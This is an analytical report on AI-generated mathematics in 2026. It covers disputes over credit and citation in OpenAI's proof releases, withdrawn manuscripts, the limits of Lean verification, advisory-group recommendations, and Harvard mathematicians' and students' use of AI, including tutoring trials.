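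In May, Wood had raised a milder form of the complaint about OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture on distances. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) quotes Wood as saying that the literature contained "closely related ideas" that the paper did not reference properly.

The most serious accusations concern the ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August. Howlett reports two of these accusations in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One is about a result that improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of very high dimension. The result depended on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but OpenAI presented it as its own in its paper. Miller called this deliberate and systematic, and said it pointed to research misconduct.

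The other result concerned groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. It showed that at least one group cannot be approximated by simpler groups in a certain way. Its key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, a co-author of both, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and blamed the publicity, in which OpenAI had said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The company later corrected that claim.

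The evidence for plagiarism is stronger in some cases than in others. Matching labels and sentences are hard to explain except by copying. When a citation for an idea is missing, the model may have taken the idea from a paper, or it may have worked the idea out again and nobody searched the literature well enough. Nothing in Howlett's article shows that anyone at OpenAI left Miller out on purpose. Whatever the reason, a missing citation makes it harder for readers to trace an idea.

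Citations have improved but are still unreliable. In October the referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, even though the model could search the web. For ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as a base model, the number was seven. So Wood's "often" is fair if it refers to missing credit, but the evidence for outright copying is mostly the Möbius problem.

### Weak explanations

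First Proof's June scores contain almost no information about writing quality, because the organizers had told referees to give any correct, comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. In their comments, which are more useful, referees repeatedly complained that AI solutions worked through routine steps in great detail and then hurried past the hardest one, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". This is probably the worst way to distribute the detail, since specialists can fill in routine steps themselves and read a proof mainly for the hard one. Some solutions also cited papers that did not contain the result they were cited for.

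First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) states that referees scored exposition separately for October. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Only one of its ten answers was wrong, so at least two correct answers were badly explained.

ProofCouncil's better citations suggest that some of these faults come from lack of effort rather than a fixed limit of the models. Its run cost about $190 per problem, so 722 manuscripts would cost roughly $136,000 at that price, far less than the millions of dollars OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's manuscripts can be much longer than First Proof's solutions, but money alone does not explain the poor citations. Exposition may be harder to fix, because ProofCouncil still did badly on it.

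### Errors in the October release

OpenAI warned from the start that some of its manuscripts could be wrong. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the guide to the repository cautioned readers about results without a formalization. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day.

One of the three, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, dated 18 September, dealt with part of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The conjecture predicts that certain features of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Weil classes are features of this kind, and they are a well-known test case because the smaller spaces are particularly hard to find.

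OpenAI published the manuscript on 6 October, 18 days after the date on it. On 7 October the company announced that it had found a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two dependent manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One wrong sign can ruin a long proof. If an argument needs two terms to cancel, as in a − a = 0, the wrong sign leaves 2a instead, and every later step that relied on the zero fails.

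OpenAI withdrew the three papers rather than repair the argument. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the company attached an explanation of the gap to each paper. A spokesperson said OpenAI welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it could not fix.

The same report also describes the fourteen manuscripts that OpenAI revised. Only some of them needed repairs to a proof. Others needed a corrected statement or clearer assumptions, and one change just updated an old reference.

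Withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This rate is a minimum, because specialists had read only a small part of the release by then. It is also not obviously worse than the rate for human work. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research at this level, and some of First Proof's human contributors had to revise their solutions after a referee read them.

An unusual number of AI-written results can depend on other unchecked results. Human mathematicians also build on recent work, but usually after some specialists have had time to read it. OpenAI published chains of dependent manuscripts at once, so one sign error led to the removal of three. The proof about equations with solutions in fractions carries the same risk because it relies on two other proofs from the release.

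### What a Lean check settles

A complete Lean check would have caught a sign error like this one, so the three withdrawn manuscripts almost certainly hadn't been fully checked in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, so readers no longer need to search thousands of lines for a mistake. They still need to know whether the theorem as written is the one they care about.

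A question that Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus posed in 1948 shows how this can go wrong. They asked whether, for every whole number n from 2 upwards, the fraction 4/n is a sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For n = 5 it is:

4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20

Someone might write the general claim in Lean like this:

`∀ n : ℕ, 2 ≤ n → ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ 4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z`

In words, for every natural number n of at least 2, there are positive natural numbers x, y and z that satisfy the equation. The symbol ℕ marks all these numbers as natural numbers, and Lean rounds down to a whole number when it divides one natural number by another. In Lean's arithmetic, 4/5 and 1/2 are therefore both 0, so the statement is not the faithful translation it appears to be.

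This makes the claim trivial. If n is 5 or more, 4/n rounds down to 0, and choosing x = y = z = 2 gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. Only three cases are left:

- For n = 2, the left side is 2, and x = 1, y = 1, z = 2 gives 1 + 1 + 0.
- For n = 3, the left side rounds down to 1, and x = 1, y = 2, z = 2 gives 1 + 0 + 0.
- For n = 4, the left side is exactly 1, and the same choice works.

Lean would rightly accept this proof, but it doesn't answer Erdős and Straus's question. The mistake is easily corrected by telling Lean to do the division with fractions instead of natural numbers. Anyone who knows Lean well would probably notice it in a one-line statement, but it is much harder to notice in a long statement that relies on newly written definitions, because each definition could contain a similar mistake.

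Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. They were much less worried about the theorem on the zeta function, because its statement is short and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. A formalization can also be partial, for example if it assumes other theorems without proving them. This is reasonable if those theorems are well established but risky if they come from the same release.

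Even a perfect formalization wouldn't address any of Wood's four charges, because Lean doesn't check citations or explanations. A Harvard CMSA meeting of 32 mathematicians on 22–23 October reached a similar view. *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof should "supplement existing mathematical practice", with subject experts guiding the libraries of definitions and theorems it depends on.

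### Records and responsibility

Wood's criticism about documentation closely fits the October release. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs, under 3% of the 372 result families. Leech and colleagues object to calling these "reasoning traces", because the summaries compress the model's attempts rather than record them.

Prompts can contain mathematical help. A mathematician who tells a model which method to try has done part of the work. Without the prompt, readers can't tell how much the model did alone or learn how to get similar results themselves. First Proof publishes logs for every system it tests, which shows that full records are possible. However, those logs cover ten short problems, and a company may have commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model's reasoning private.

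Responsibility is less clear-cut. OpenAI corrects and withdraws its papers, and it wrote "We take responsibility" in its August reply to Howlett. But mathematicians also expect an author who understands the argument, has checked it and can answer questions about it in a seminar. OpenAI presented no such person for most of the October manuscripts, so Wood's "usually" seems right on this charge.

### The Advisory Group and its requests

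Wood had a chance to raise these points with OpenAI directly. After the Fields medallists' declaration of 11 September, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming its own advisory board. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that they declined and organized independently because they did not want a special relationship with one company. The group, abbreviated AGMAI, gives a slightly friendlier account, saying that the mathematicians chose independence "in agreement with OpenAI" and then invited others to join.

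Its nine members are:

- François Charles (ENS-PSL, Paris)
- Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study and GSSI)
- Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge)
- Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London)
- Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley and the Simons Institute)
- Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford and the Isaac Newton Institute)
- Ravi Vakil (Stanford)
- Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study)
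- Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard)

Srivastava also helps run First Proof. Gowers and Hairer had made opposite decisions about whether to sign the medallists' declaration, so the group started with differing views.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) argues that recent AI results showed "abject levels of scholarship", and that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi, a mathematician, replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them these standards if they had cared. In the same post, Hairer concedes that the group's nine members are not a representative sample of mathematicians, that companies could ignore their advice, and that it would be naive to expect no publicity spin. Hairer adds that, apart from confidentiality requirements, members have signed nothing that limits their public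 statements.

AGMAI collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The rest is practical advice for companies that continue anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should publish and explain it in the traditional way. If nobody understands it yet, the company should take on the extra duties listed below. OpenAI answered a week later in its announcement of the October release.

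| What the Advisory Group asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
| --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it would continue |
| Search for and cite related work, and rewrite proofs in a normal mathematical style | Promised further improvements in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
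| Publish the prompts and summarized reasoning for each result | Did so for ten |
| Publish the time and estimated cost for each result | Published estimates of computing, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Published complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
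| Pay for work on human understanding, with independent nonprofits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI wrote that it had "drawn on" the Advisory Group's advice, and it did for the Lean files and the statistics on attempts. The statistics on failures are especially valuable because they let readers judge the 372 successes against the problems OpenAI did not solve. The promise of funding also partly follows the advice, but the announcement did not say who would choose the projects. The group had wanted neither itself nor the companies to choose them.

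A week was not long to improve 722 manuscripts, and the group had also asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible. This may excuse some of the poor exposition, but it is a much weaker excuse for the missing prompts. Dent reported that most of the results came from a single prompt, so OpenAI presumably had those prompts on file and could have published them with little work.

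The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians who campaign against AI's influence on their subject, condemned the release the next day. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao republished on his blog, accuses OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of the Advisory Group's advice and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation is accurate about the advice's opening request, but the statement omits that the Advisory Group wrote everything after that request on the assumption that companies might not comply.

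OpenAI defended testing its internal models further on mathematics, saying this would help it develop better tools for scientists sooner. It also said it was working to release the model that produced the October results. Releasing it would meet part of the Advisory Group's objection, since outside mathematicians could then question the model about its proofs and ask it for the missing references.

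## Which uses of AI do Harvard mathematicians accept, and which do they refuse?

GPT-6 Astra solved most of First Proof's October 2026 research problems for a few dollars each. But none of the Harvard mathematicians whom Tang and Zhao quote by name describes using AI to find a proof. Those who use it do so for supporting work, and some faculty told the Crimson that they avoid relying on it for ideas, solutions or proofs.

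### From literature search to no AI at all

Of the people quoted, Tomer Schlank reports using AI the most in research, and finds it most effective "so far" for literature search and coding. Mathematicians in different fields often give the same object different names, so a keyword search can easily miss a relevant paper, but a language model can search from a description. Language models make mistakes, but anyone can open a suggested paper or run a program on a case where they already know the answer, while a suggested proof can take days to check.

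The words "so far" imply that Schlank might use AI for more as it improves. But Schlank also has an ethical objection to using AI to solve mathematical problems, and a better model would not remove that objection.

Michał Szachniewicz uses AI for routine tasks such as cleaning up lecture notes. This is low-risk because a lecturer knows what the notes should contain and can spot most errors. He prefers discussing problems with other mathematicians to "sitting and typing" with ChatGPT. Thurston's observation that specialists explain new ideas to each other fastest in person supports this preference.

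Lorenzo Riva avoids AI in his research, largely because he worries that models could plagiarize his work. More capable models would, if anything, increase that worry, since they could do more with his work.

Michael Hopkins, another Harvard professor, discussed AI-written proofs at a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 16 November. "The papers themselves are nonsense," Hopkins said, according to WebWire's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, a copy of MIT's article on the event. He added that the proofs contain "strange ideas" and that there is still "a sense of AI math versus human math". Many of OpenAI's theorems have complete Lean proofs, so Hopkins was probably criticizing the papers as explanations rather than claiming that the theorems are false. His quoted remarks don't show whether he uses AI for anything else.

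### How many papers disclose AI use

Outside Harvard, disclosed use grew very quickly in 2026. Most mathematicians post preprints, which are papers not yet reviewed by a journal, on the site arXiv. The share of mathematics preprints there that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. The two figures may come from different ways of counting, but disclosure clearly increased.

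Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, about a quarter of those that acknowledged using it. The cautious habits the Crimson found at Harvard were therefore fairly normal that summer, even among mathematicians who acknowledged using AI.

These figures measure disclosure, so part of the rise could come from authors becoming more open about what they were already doing. In September, Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University went through a week of new papers in two fields to see what they disclosed. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie describes wanting to politely remind authors that they are responsible for reporting their methods. Such a count would still miss some uses, because Szachniewicz's lecture notes are not a research paper and few authors have ever listed the search tools they used to find references.

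### Training, search and prompts

Riva told the Crimson that AI may or may not draw on his work, depending on how widely a model can search the internet. He also said that authors should control whether their papers "are being used for training or not". Search is separate from training, and authors have different powers over each. Users can also give a model a mathematician's work in a prompt.

Suppose that someone has found a new trick for estimating an integral and written it up.

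To train a model, a company collects an enormous amount of text, and its software repeatedly has the model predict the next word. After each attempt, the software slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model to improve the prediction. The model doesn't keep a file of the paper, although it can memorize passages that appear often in the text. It may later use the paper's trick without any record of its source, and nobody can reliably remove one paper's influence without retraining the model.

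Searching doesn't change the model's parameters. While working on a question, the model looks for relevant pages, then opens and reads the paper. A log can record which pages it opened, so the company could check afterwards whether the model should have cited the paper.

The author, or someone else with the draft, may paste it into a prompt. The model can use the trick in its answer straight away. The company may also store the conversation and, depending on the account, use it to train a later model.

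Authors have the least control over whether AI models are trained on their papers. They can post a notice asking automated collectors to stay off their websites, but collectors can ignore it, and it has no effect on copies elsewhere. Copyright protects a paper's wording but not its theorems or techniques. Even if Riva could withdraw all his papers, a model could still learn his ideas from other people's papers that explain them.

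An author can keep a paper out of search by not posting it on the open web, but that also hides it from human readers. Taking it down later may not help. OpenAI says its Navier–Stokes agents could read a cached, or stored, copy of the internet, and such a copy can still contain pages that have since been removed.

Mathematicians have much more control over whether their prompts are used for training. By default OpenAI does not train on what enterprise customers type or receive, Axios reported, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. A draft is even less likely to be used if its author, coauthors and referees never give it to an AI tool.

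So Riva's abstention protects his unpublished drafts but does almost nothing for his published papers. His demand is also harder to defend for published work. Mathematicians have never controlled who learns from a paper once it is out, and a reader who uses a theorem normally owes its author only a citation. Riva could reply that a company selling access to a model is not an ordinary reader, especially if the model leaves out the citation. His demand is easier to defend for an unpublished draft, because the author hasn't yet offered it to anyone.

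### Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI

This is why the Navier–Stokes dispute worried mathematicians so much. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for about a year on closely related problems, with help from several companies' models. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. OpenAI began its own work on 1 September, and on 6 September Buckmaster spoke with OpenAI staff, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research. Buckmaster published an account of those conversations the next day.

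| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account | What is established |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why did OpenAI start? | News of the pair's progress had reached the company | It heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen | The rumours concerned the pair, as OpenAI later realized |
| Did the pair's drafts help the model? | Does not know; asked about training and got no answer | Nobody accessed the drafts to solve the problem | No public evidence shows that they did |
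| Where did the method come from? | Almost nobody else was using a smooth force | It gave agents every version of the problem, and the proofs differ | Both teams relied heavily on published work by two other mathematicians |
| Who was to get credit? | Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic | It offered a joint announcement; Bubeck calls the allegations false | The accounts conflict |

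Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026), and told Wired that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

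He is suspicious mainly because of the method. When he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, he took it as "a bright red flag". Diego Córdoba of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University developed this approach. Quanta Magazine describes their strategy as a radical departure from what most specialists were doing, so it would be surprising if a second team chose it by chance within a few weeks.

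OpenAI's agents could still have found the approach without Buckmaster's drafts, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The Clay Institute's rules also allow a smooth force, so the agents, which tried every version of the problem, would have had to consider one anyway. For the Euler equations, the two teams proved different things, since Buckmaster and Alpöge used a force and OpenAI's agents did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared to be different, but Buckmaster disputed this.

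OpenAI's denials changed within a day. On 8 September the company wrote that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. De-identifying data means removing names and other personal details, which protects users' privacy but leaves a proof strategy just as useful.

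On the evening of 9 September the company told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026). That period begins in early July, so the statement covers the breakthrough of 15 August but not drafts from earlier in the year. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. For the earlier drafts and Alpöge's prompts, the company's much weaker statement of 8 September still seems to apply.

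It is also unclear whether Buckmaster was using Codex through an enterprise agreement or as an individual. OpenAI's default rules on training differ between the two.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question from public information. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no proof that the pair's private work had trained the model, but asked whether anyone can trace where a closed model's ideas came from. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. To be useful, it would need OpenAI's training records, the earliest prompts, and the settings on the pair's accounts.

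Riva wants to keep his work out of the models without hiding it from his colleagues. The Navier–Stokes episode suggests that sharing work with colleagues may become the harder part. Both sides accept that OpenAI started on the problem because of a rumour. Altman admitted as much: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Even perfect control over training data would not have prevented this, because nobody can opt out of being talked about. Terence Tao drew the same lesson, warning that mathematicians now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science".

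### The profit motive

Schlank told the Crimson of "serious concerns" about the ethics of using AI models to solve mathematical problems, arguing that the companies' profit incentive conflicts with the pursuit of knowledge. Tang and Zhao give this argument in one sentence without illustrating it, but there is an example in the same dispute.

OpenAI wrote that it released the Navier–Stokes proof "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". A company that wants to show progress has good reason to pick a famous problem and solve it before a competitor. Mathematicians also like to be first, but they need a proof that others can learn from. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge would have preferred to spend weeks making their own AI-assisted proofs readable, but that outside pressure made them publish sooner. If so, the race made the published mathematics worse on their side too.

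As Axios pointed out, a company that sells research tools can now compete with the scientists who buy them, using far greater resources. OpenAI representatives told reporters that a customer would have had to pay about $15 million for an effort like the Navier–Stokes one. University mathematicians can't spend that much on a problem, and some of them are paying OpenAI for tools.

OpenAI replies that it wants to help scientists do research "that benefits all of humanity", and that the public should know how quickly AI is advancing. It published the proof and its formalization for anyone to read, and did not claim the $1 million prize. This cost the company little, since the publicity was worth far more to it than the prize, but mathematicians still got the proof.

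A profit motive does not have to spoil research. That depends on how much of the work the company shares. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 at Bell Labs, a telephone company's laboratory, and he published and explained his ideas in the company's own journal. OpenAI shared its proofs but withheld the model and most of the October prompts, and Schlank's objection is most convincing on this point.

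András Juhász of Oxford argues for cooperation in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits to fearing for mathematicians' jobs, including his own, but thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the aim of research. He says the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both, and that mathematicians should not keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". This is a good reply to anyone who wants companies to leave famous problems alone. It is a weaker reply to Schlank, because the same aim applies to companies, and a method that stays inside an unreleased model adds nothing to public knowledge.

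Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both at MIT, accept in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI companies' business interests do not necessarily match those of mathematicians. But they think mathematicians are unlikely to stop the changes AI is bringing, or even slow them much, and should try to influence them instead. They welcome the Advisory Group for this reason.

On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are contributing cash, tools and computing, while the foundation runs an open call for proposals. The Advisory Group had asked for a similar arrangement in September, with independent nonprofits choosing which projects to support. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, notes that some of the money pays for workshops on standards for evaluating AI, so the companies are helping to fund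 rules that will apply to their own products. An independent administrator reduces this conflict of interest, but mathematicians who hope for another grant may still be lenient with the companies.

Schlank's position rules out using AI to solve problems but allows literature search and coding, so it is easier to follow than a complete boycott. Companies presumably profit from those uses too, so someone who objects to the profit itself would have to give up AI entirely.

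### Abstaining altogether

At MIT, people who abstain from AI are called "AI vegans". Etingof and Gerovitch used the term in early October, and it came up again around the November panel. Many vegans avoid animal products because of how they are produced, regardless of taste, and a mathematician can likewise refuse AI over training data or corporate power while accepting that it works. Others abstain because they want to do the thinking themselves. Tang and Zhao report that Riva avoids AI in research but don't give his reason.

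Etingof and Gerovitch respect this choice and take the ethical concerns seriously, but they write that "there is no button to opt out", meaning that the change in the profession will affect even people who never open a chatbot. Judging by the disclosure figures, it would be hard even to avoid reading AI-assisted work. If a quarter of new preprints acknowledge AI, as in August, the chance that ten papers picked at random include none of them is about 6% (0.75^10). If half do, as in late November, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. An abstainer who refused to read such papers would miss a large part of the new research.

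Mathematicians who abstain from AI also give up the search tool that Schlank finds useful. They are more likely to overlook an earlier result under an unfamiliar name, or to spend months on something that a colleague with a chatbot could have ruled out in an afternoon. But they keep their drafts private and get all the practice of working through a problem. Nobody seems to have measured whether the benefits outweigh the losses, and the answer probably depends heavily on the field.

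Mathematicians who abstain from AI are probably hurt most when they compete with people who use it. At the MIT panel, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said "it shouldn't matter that you're first" and argued that mathematicians should find other ways to assess understanding. If universities hired on that basis, an abstainer who published slowly but explained things well would lose much less. Hopkins replied that "people are going to want to be pioneers" even if the profession stops rewarding priority. Kra answered that someone can also be a pioneer in communicating how a proof came about. An abstainer could do that, although AI models would have found more and more of the proofs.

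## Should undergraduates learn mathematics with AI or without it?

Schlank and Szachniewicz can hand routine work to a chatbot because they would notice most of its mistakes, while first-year calculus students mostly wouldn't notice them. Homework also has a different purpose from research, because nobody needs another solution to a textbook exercise. Students do the exercise so that they can solve the next one alone.

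Harvard's mathematics department has tried teaching both ways. In 2024, one introductory course, Math 21a, offered students an AI tutor. In autumn 2026, several introductory courses made their classes tech-free.

### Tech-free classes

The new policies cover classes and sections, the small groups in which Harvard teaches much of its introductory mathematics. Tang and Zhao, who reported the policies, do not name the courses covered or the devices banned. The policies could apply to many courses, since the Harvard Department of Mathematics' *Math for First Year Students* (2026) lists courses from Math Ma, which combines precalculus with calculus, to Math 55, which assumes a lot of experience with proofs.

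Homework and midterm exams may not have changed. The Harvard Department of Mathematics' catalogue entries for first-semester calculus, *Mathematics 1A (fall)* (2026), and multivariable calculus, *Mathematics 21A (fall)* (2026), mention neither AI nor devices. Harvard requires instructors to post their AI policies on Canvas, its course website, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard AI Debate Heats Up* (2026). Any AI rules for homework are probably there.

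Harvard Department of Mathematics' *Course Advising Information* (2026) describes a placement process that is "new for Fall 2026". Students still take an online exam before they arrive, but it only informs their choice of courses. On 2 September, the first day of classes, they also sat a supervised exam whose result could limit which courses they were allowed to join. The department says it wants an up-to-date picture of students' skills and wants to keep them out of overly ambitious courses. It does not mention AI, although a supervised exam also prevents students from getting help from a chatbot.

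Other Harvard courses had been moving in the same direction since well before OpenAI's announcements. *More Work, Fewer Screens* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reviewed about 4,300 syllabi. The share that banned devices in class rose from 6% in 2023–24 to about 14% in 2025–26, and the share with an AI policy rose from roughly 40% to 57%. Most of the new policies restricted AI use. The mathematics courses joined this trend, and nothing suggests that the Navier–Stokes proof caused the change.

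Brendan Kelly, who directs the introductory programme, told Tang and Zhao that the policies were meant to prioritize an education that "elevates students' skills, dispositions, and academic identities". In education research, a disposition is a habit of mind, such as staying with a problem after the first attempt fails, and a student's academic identity is, roughly, whether they see themselves as someone who can do mathematics. A chatbot can produce a correct solution without helping a student develop either, so Kelly's reason would apply even if AI tools never made mistakes. He also said he hoped to balance adopting the tools with preserving meaningful learning.

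Laura DeMarco, the director of undergraduate studies, was less specific. She said the department was "working hard" on where AI belongs in a subject that people do together. She described being a mathematician as "being part of a community of explorers together" and said she was optimistic about that community's future. She wants to protect that community, but she did not say which tools would threaten it. The department's experiment with an AI tutor provides a little evidence on that.

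### The AI tutor in Math 21a

Eva Politou, a preceptor (a member of the teaching staff) in the mathematics department, got the idea at a January 2024 symposium where Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, spoke. Kestin had built TeachGPT, a system that lets instructors create their own AI tutors. The Harvard Department of Mathematics' *Newsletter* for 2024–25 describes what Politou did with it.

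Over the summer, Politou and two undergraduates, Ari Kaufman and Milan Naropanth, briefed the tutor on each workshop problem much as they would have briefed a new human course assistant. They wrote out solutions, common misconceptions and the different ways a student might approach the problem. The hardest part was getting the tutor to guide students instead of just giving them information. Kaufman recalled that the answers visibly improved when they replaced "You're a math tutor" with "You're the world's best math tutor" and told the model to think carefully, step by step. Listing the skills each problem was supposed to teach also made the tutor less likely to help too much.

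Suppose a student has to find the point on the plane x + 2y + 2z = 9 closest to the origin. An ordinary chatbot will give the answer, (1, 2, 2), and show the working. A tutor might instead ask which direction the shortest line from the origin to the plane takes. The student has to realize that this line meets the plane at a right angle, so it runs in the direction (1, 2, 2), given by the coefficients of the equation. A point t(1, 2, 2) lies on the plane when 9t = 9, so t = 1 and the distance is 3. A common mistake would be to check only the points where the plane crosses the axes, which are all at least 4.5 away. If the staff have described this mistake in advance, the tutor can recognize it and ask about it.

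In autumn 2024 Politou let students choose between this tutor and the usual workshops with human course assistants. About three-quarters chose the human assistants. This surprised her at first, but she later reasoned that first-year students "come to class to meet people and make friends". Students could switch halfway through the semester, and more moved to the AI tutor than away from it. They liked being able to work at any hour and to ask about their own difficulties in private.

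Politou also wanted students to practise asking questions. She intended her tutor to respond only when a student asked it something, so that students would have to work out what they didn't understand and decide for themselves when they had understood enough. But after a student's first question, the tutor kept asking follow-up questions, which she wanted to reduce the following year.

None of this shows whether students learned more. They chose their own format, so the two groups could have differed from the start in confidence, ability or free time. Megan Selbach-Allen, an education researcher in the department, collected the tutor's logs, videos of the human-led workshops and survey answers from students who agreed to take part. When the newsletter appeared, she was early in the analysis. She hoped to submit a paper by the end of the summer and expected the results to be "nuanced".

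The students' choices support part of DeMarco's optimism, since most preferred other people when they had the option. The later switching is less encouraging for her, because a private tutor that is always available gives students one less reason to turn up.

### Two controlled trials

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course. In autumn 2023, 194 students took two lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. For the first lesson, half of the students worked at home with the tutor while the other half attended class. They swapped for the second, so the result can't be due to one group being stronger.

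The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, which earlier research had found more effective than lectures. Students solved problems in groups with help from instructors. They took a short test before and after each lesson. The median score rose from 2.75 to 3.5 after the class and to 4.5 after the AI lesson, so the rise was more than twice as large with the tutor. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, while the class took an hour.

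These effects are large, but they were measured immediately after each of two lessons, so they are little evidence of what students remembered at the end of the semester. Kestin had also built the system he was testing. The trial compared a self-paced lesson with AI to a class without it, so part of the gain may have come from letting students set their own pace. A third group taking the same self-paced lesson without the chatbot could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the pacing.

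*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, also in autumn 2023, with nearly a thousand students in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on the same material without notes or AI. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some had only their notes and textbooks. Others had a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor version with instructions not to give away the answer and with solutions, typical mistakes and suitable hints that teachers had supplied.

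| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. They did worse in the exam than students who had never had AI, but they didn't believe they had learned less. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to let students decide whether to use AI.

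The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but didn't improve exam scores. A high mark on work done with AI is therefore very weak evidence of learning, even if the AI was a well-designed tutor.

The most likely reason the AI tutor helped so much at Harvard and not in Turkey is that the two tutors were used differently. In Turkey, a teacher had already explained the topic and the AI helped only with practice, while Kestin's tutor replaced the whole class and explained new material at each student's own speed. Harvard undergraduates may also be more willing to work through a hint than teenagers in a compulsory lesson. Two studies aren't enough to tell how much each difference mattered.

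Both trials used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now far out of date. In the Turkish experiment, the ordinary chatbot got the problems right only about half the time, while a 2026 model would rarely get one wrong. This could change the result in either direction. Wrong answers probably misled some students, and that harm would mostly disappear. But students who copy from a chatbot that is wrong half the time have some reason to check its answers, and better models remove that reason. The two tutors depended less on the model's ability because staff had already given them the solutions. So the finding that a careful tutor does no harm will probably hold for newer models, but the size of the harm from an ordinary chatbot is much less certain.

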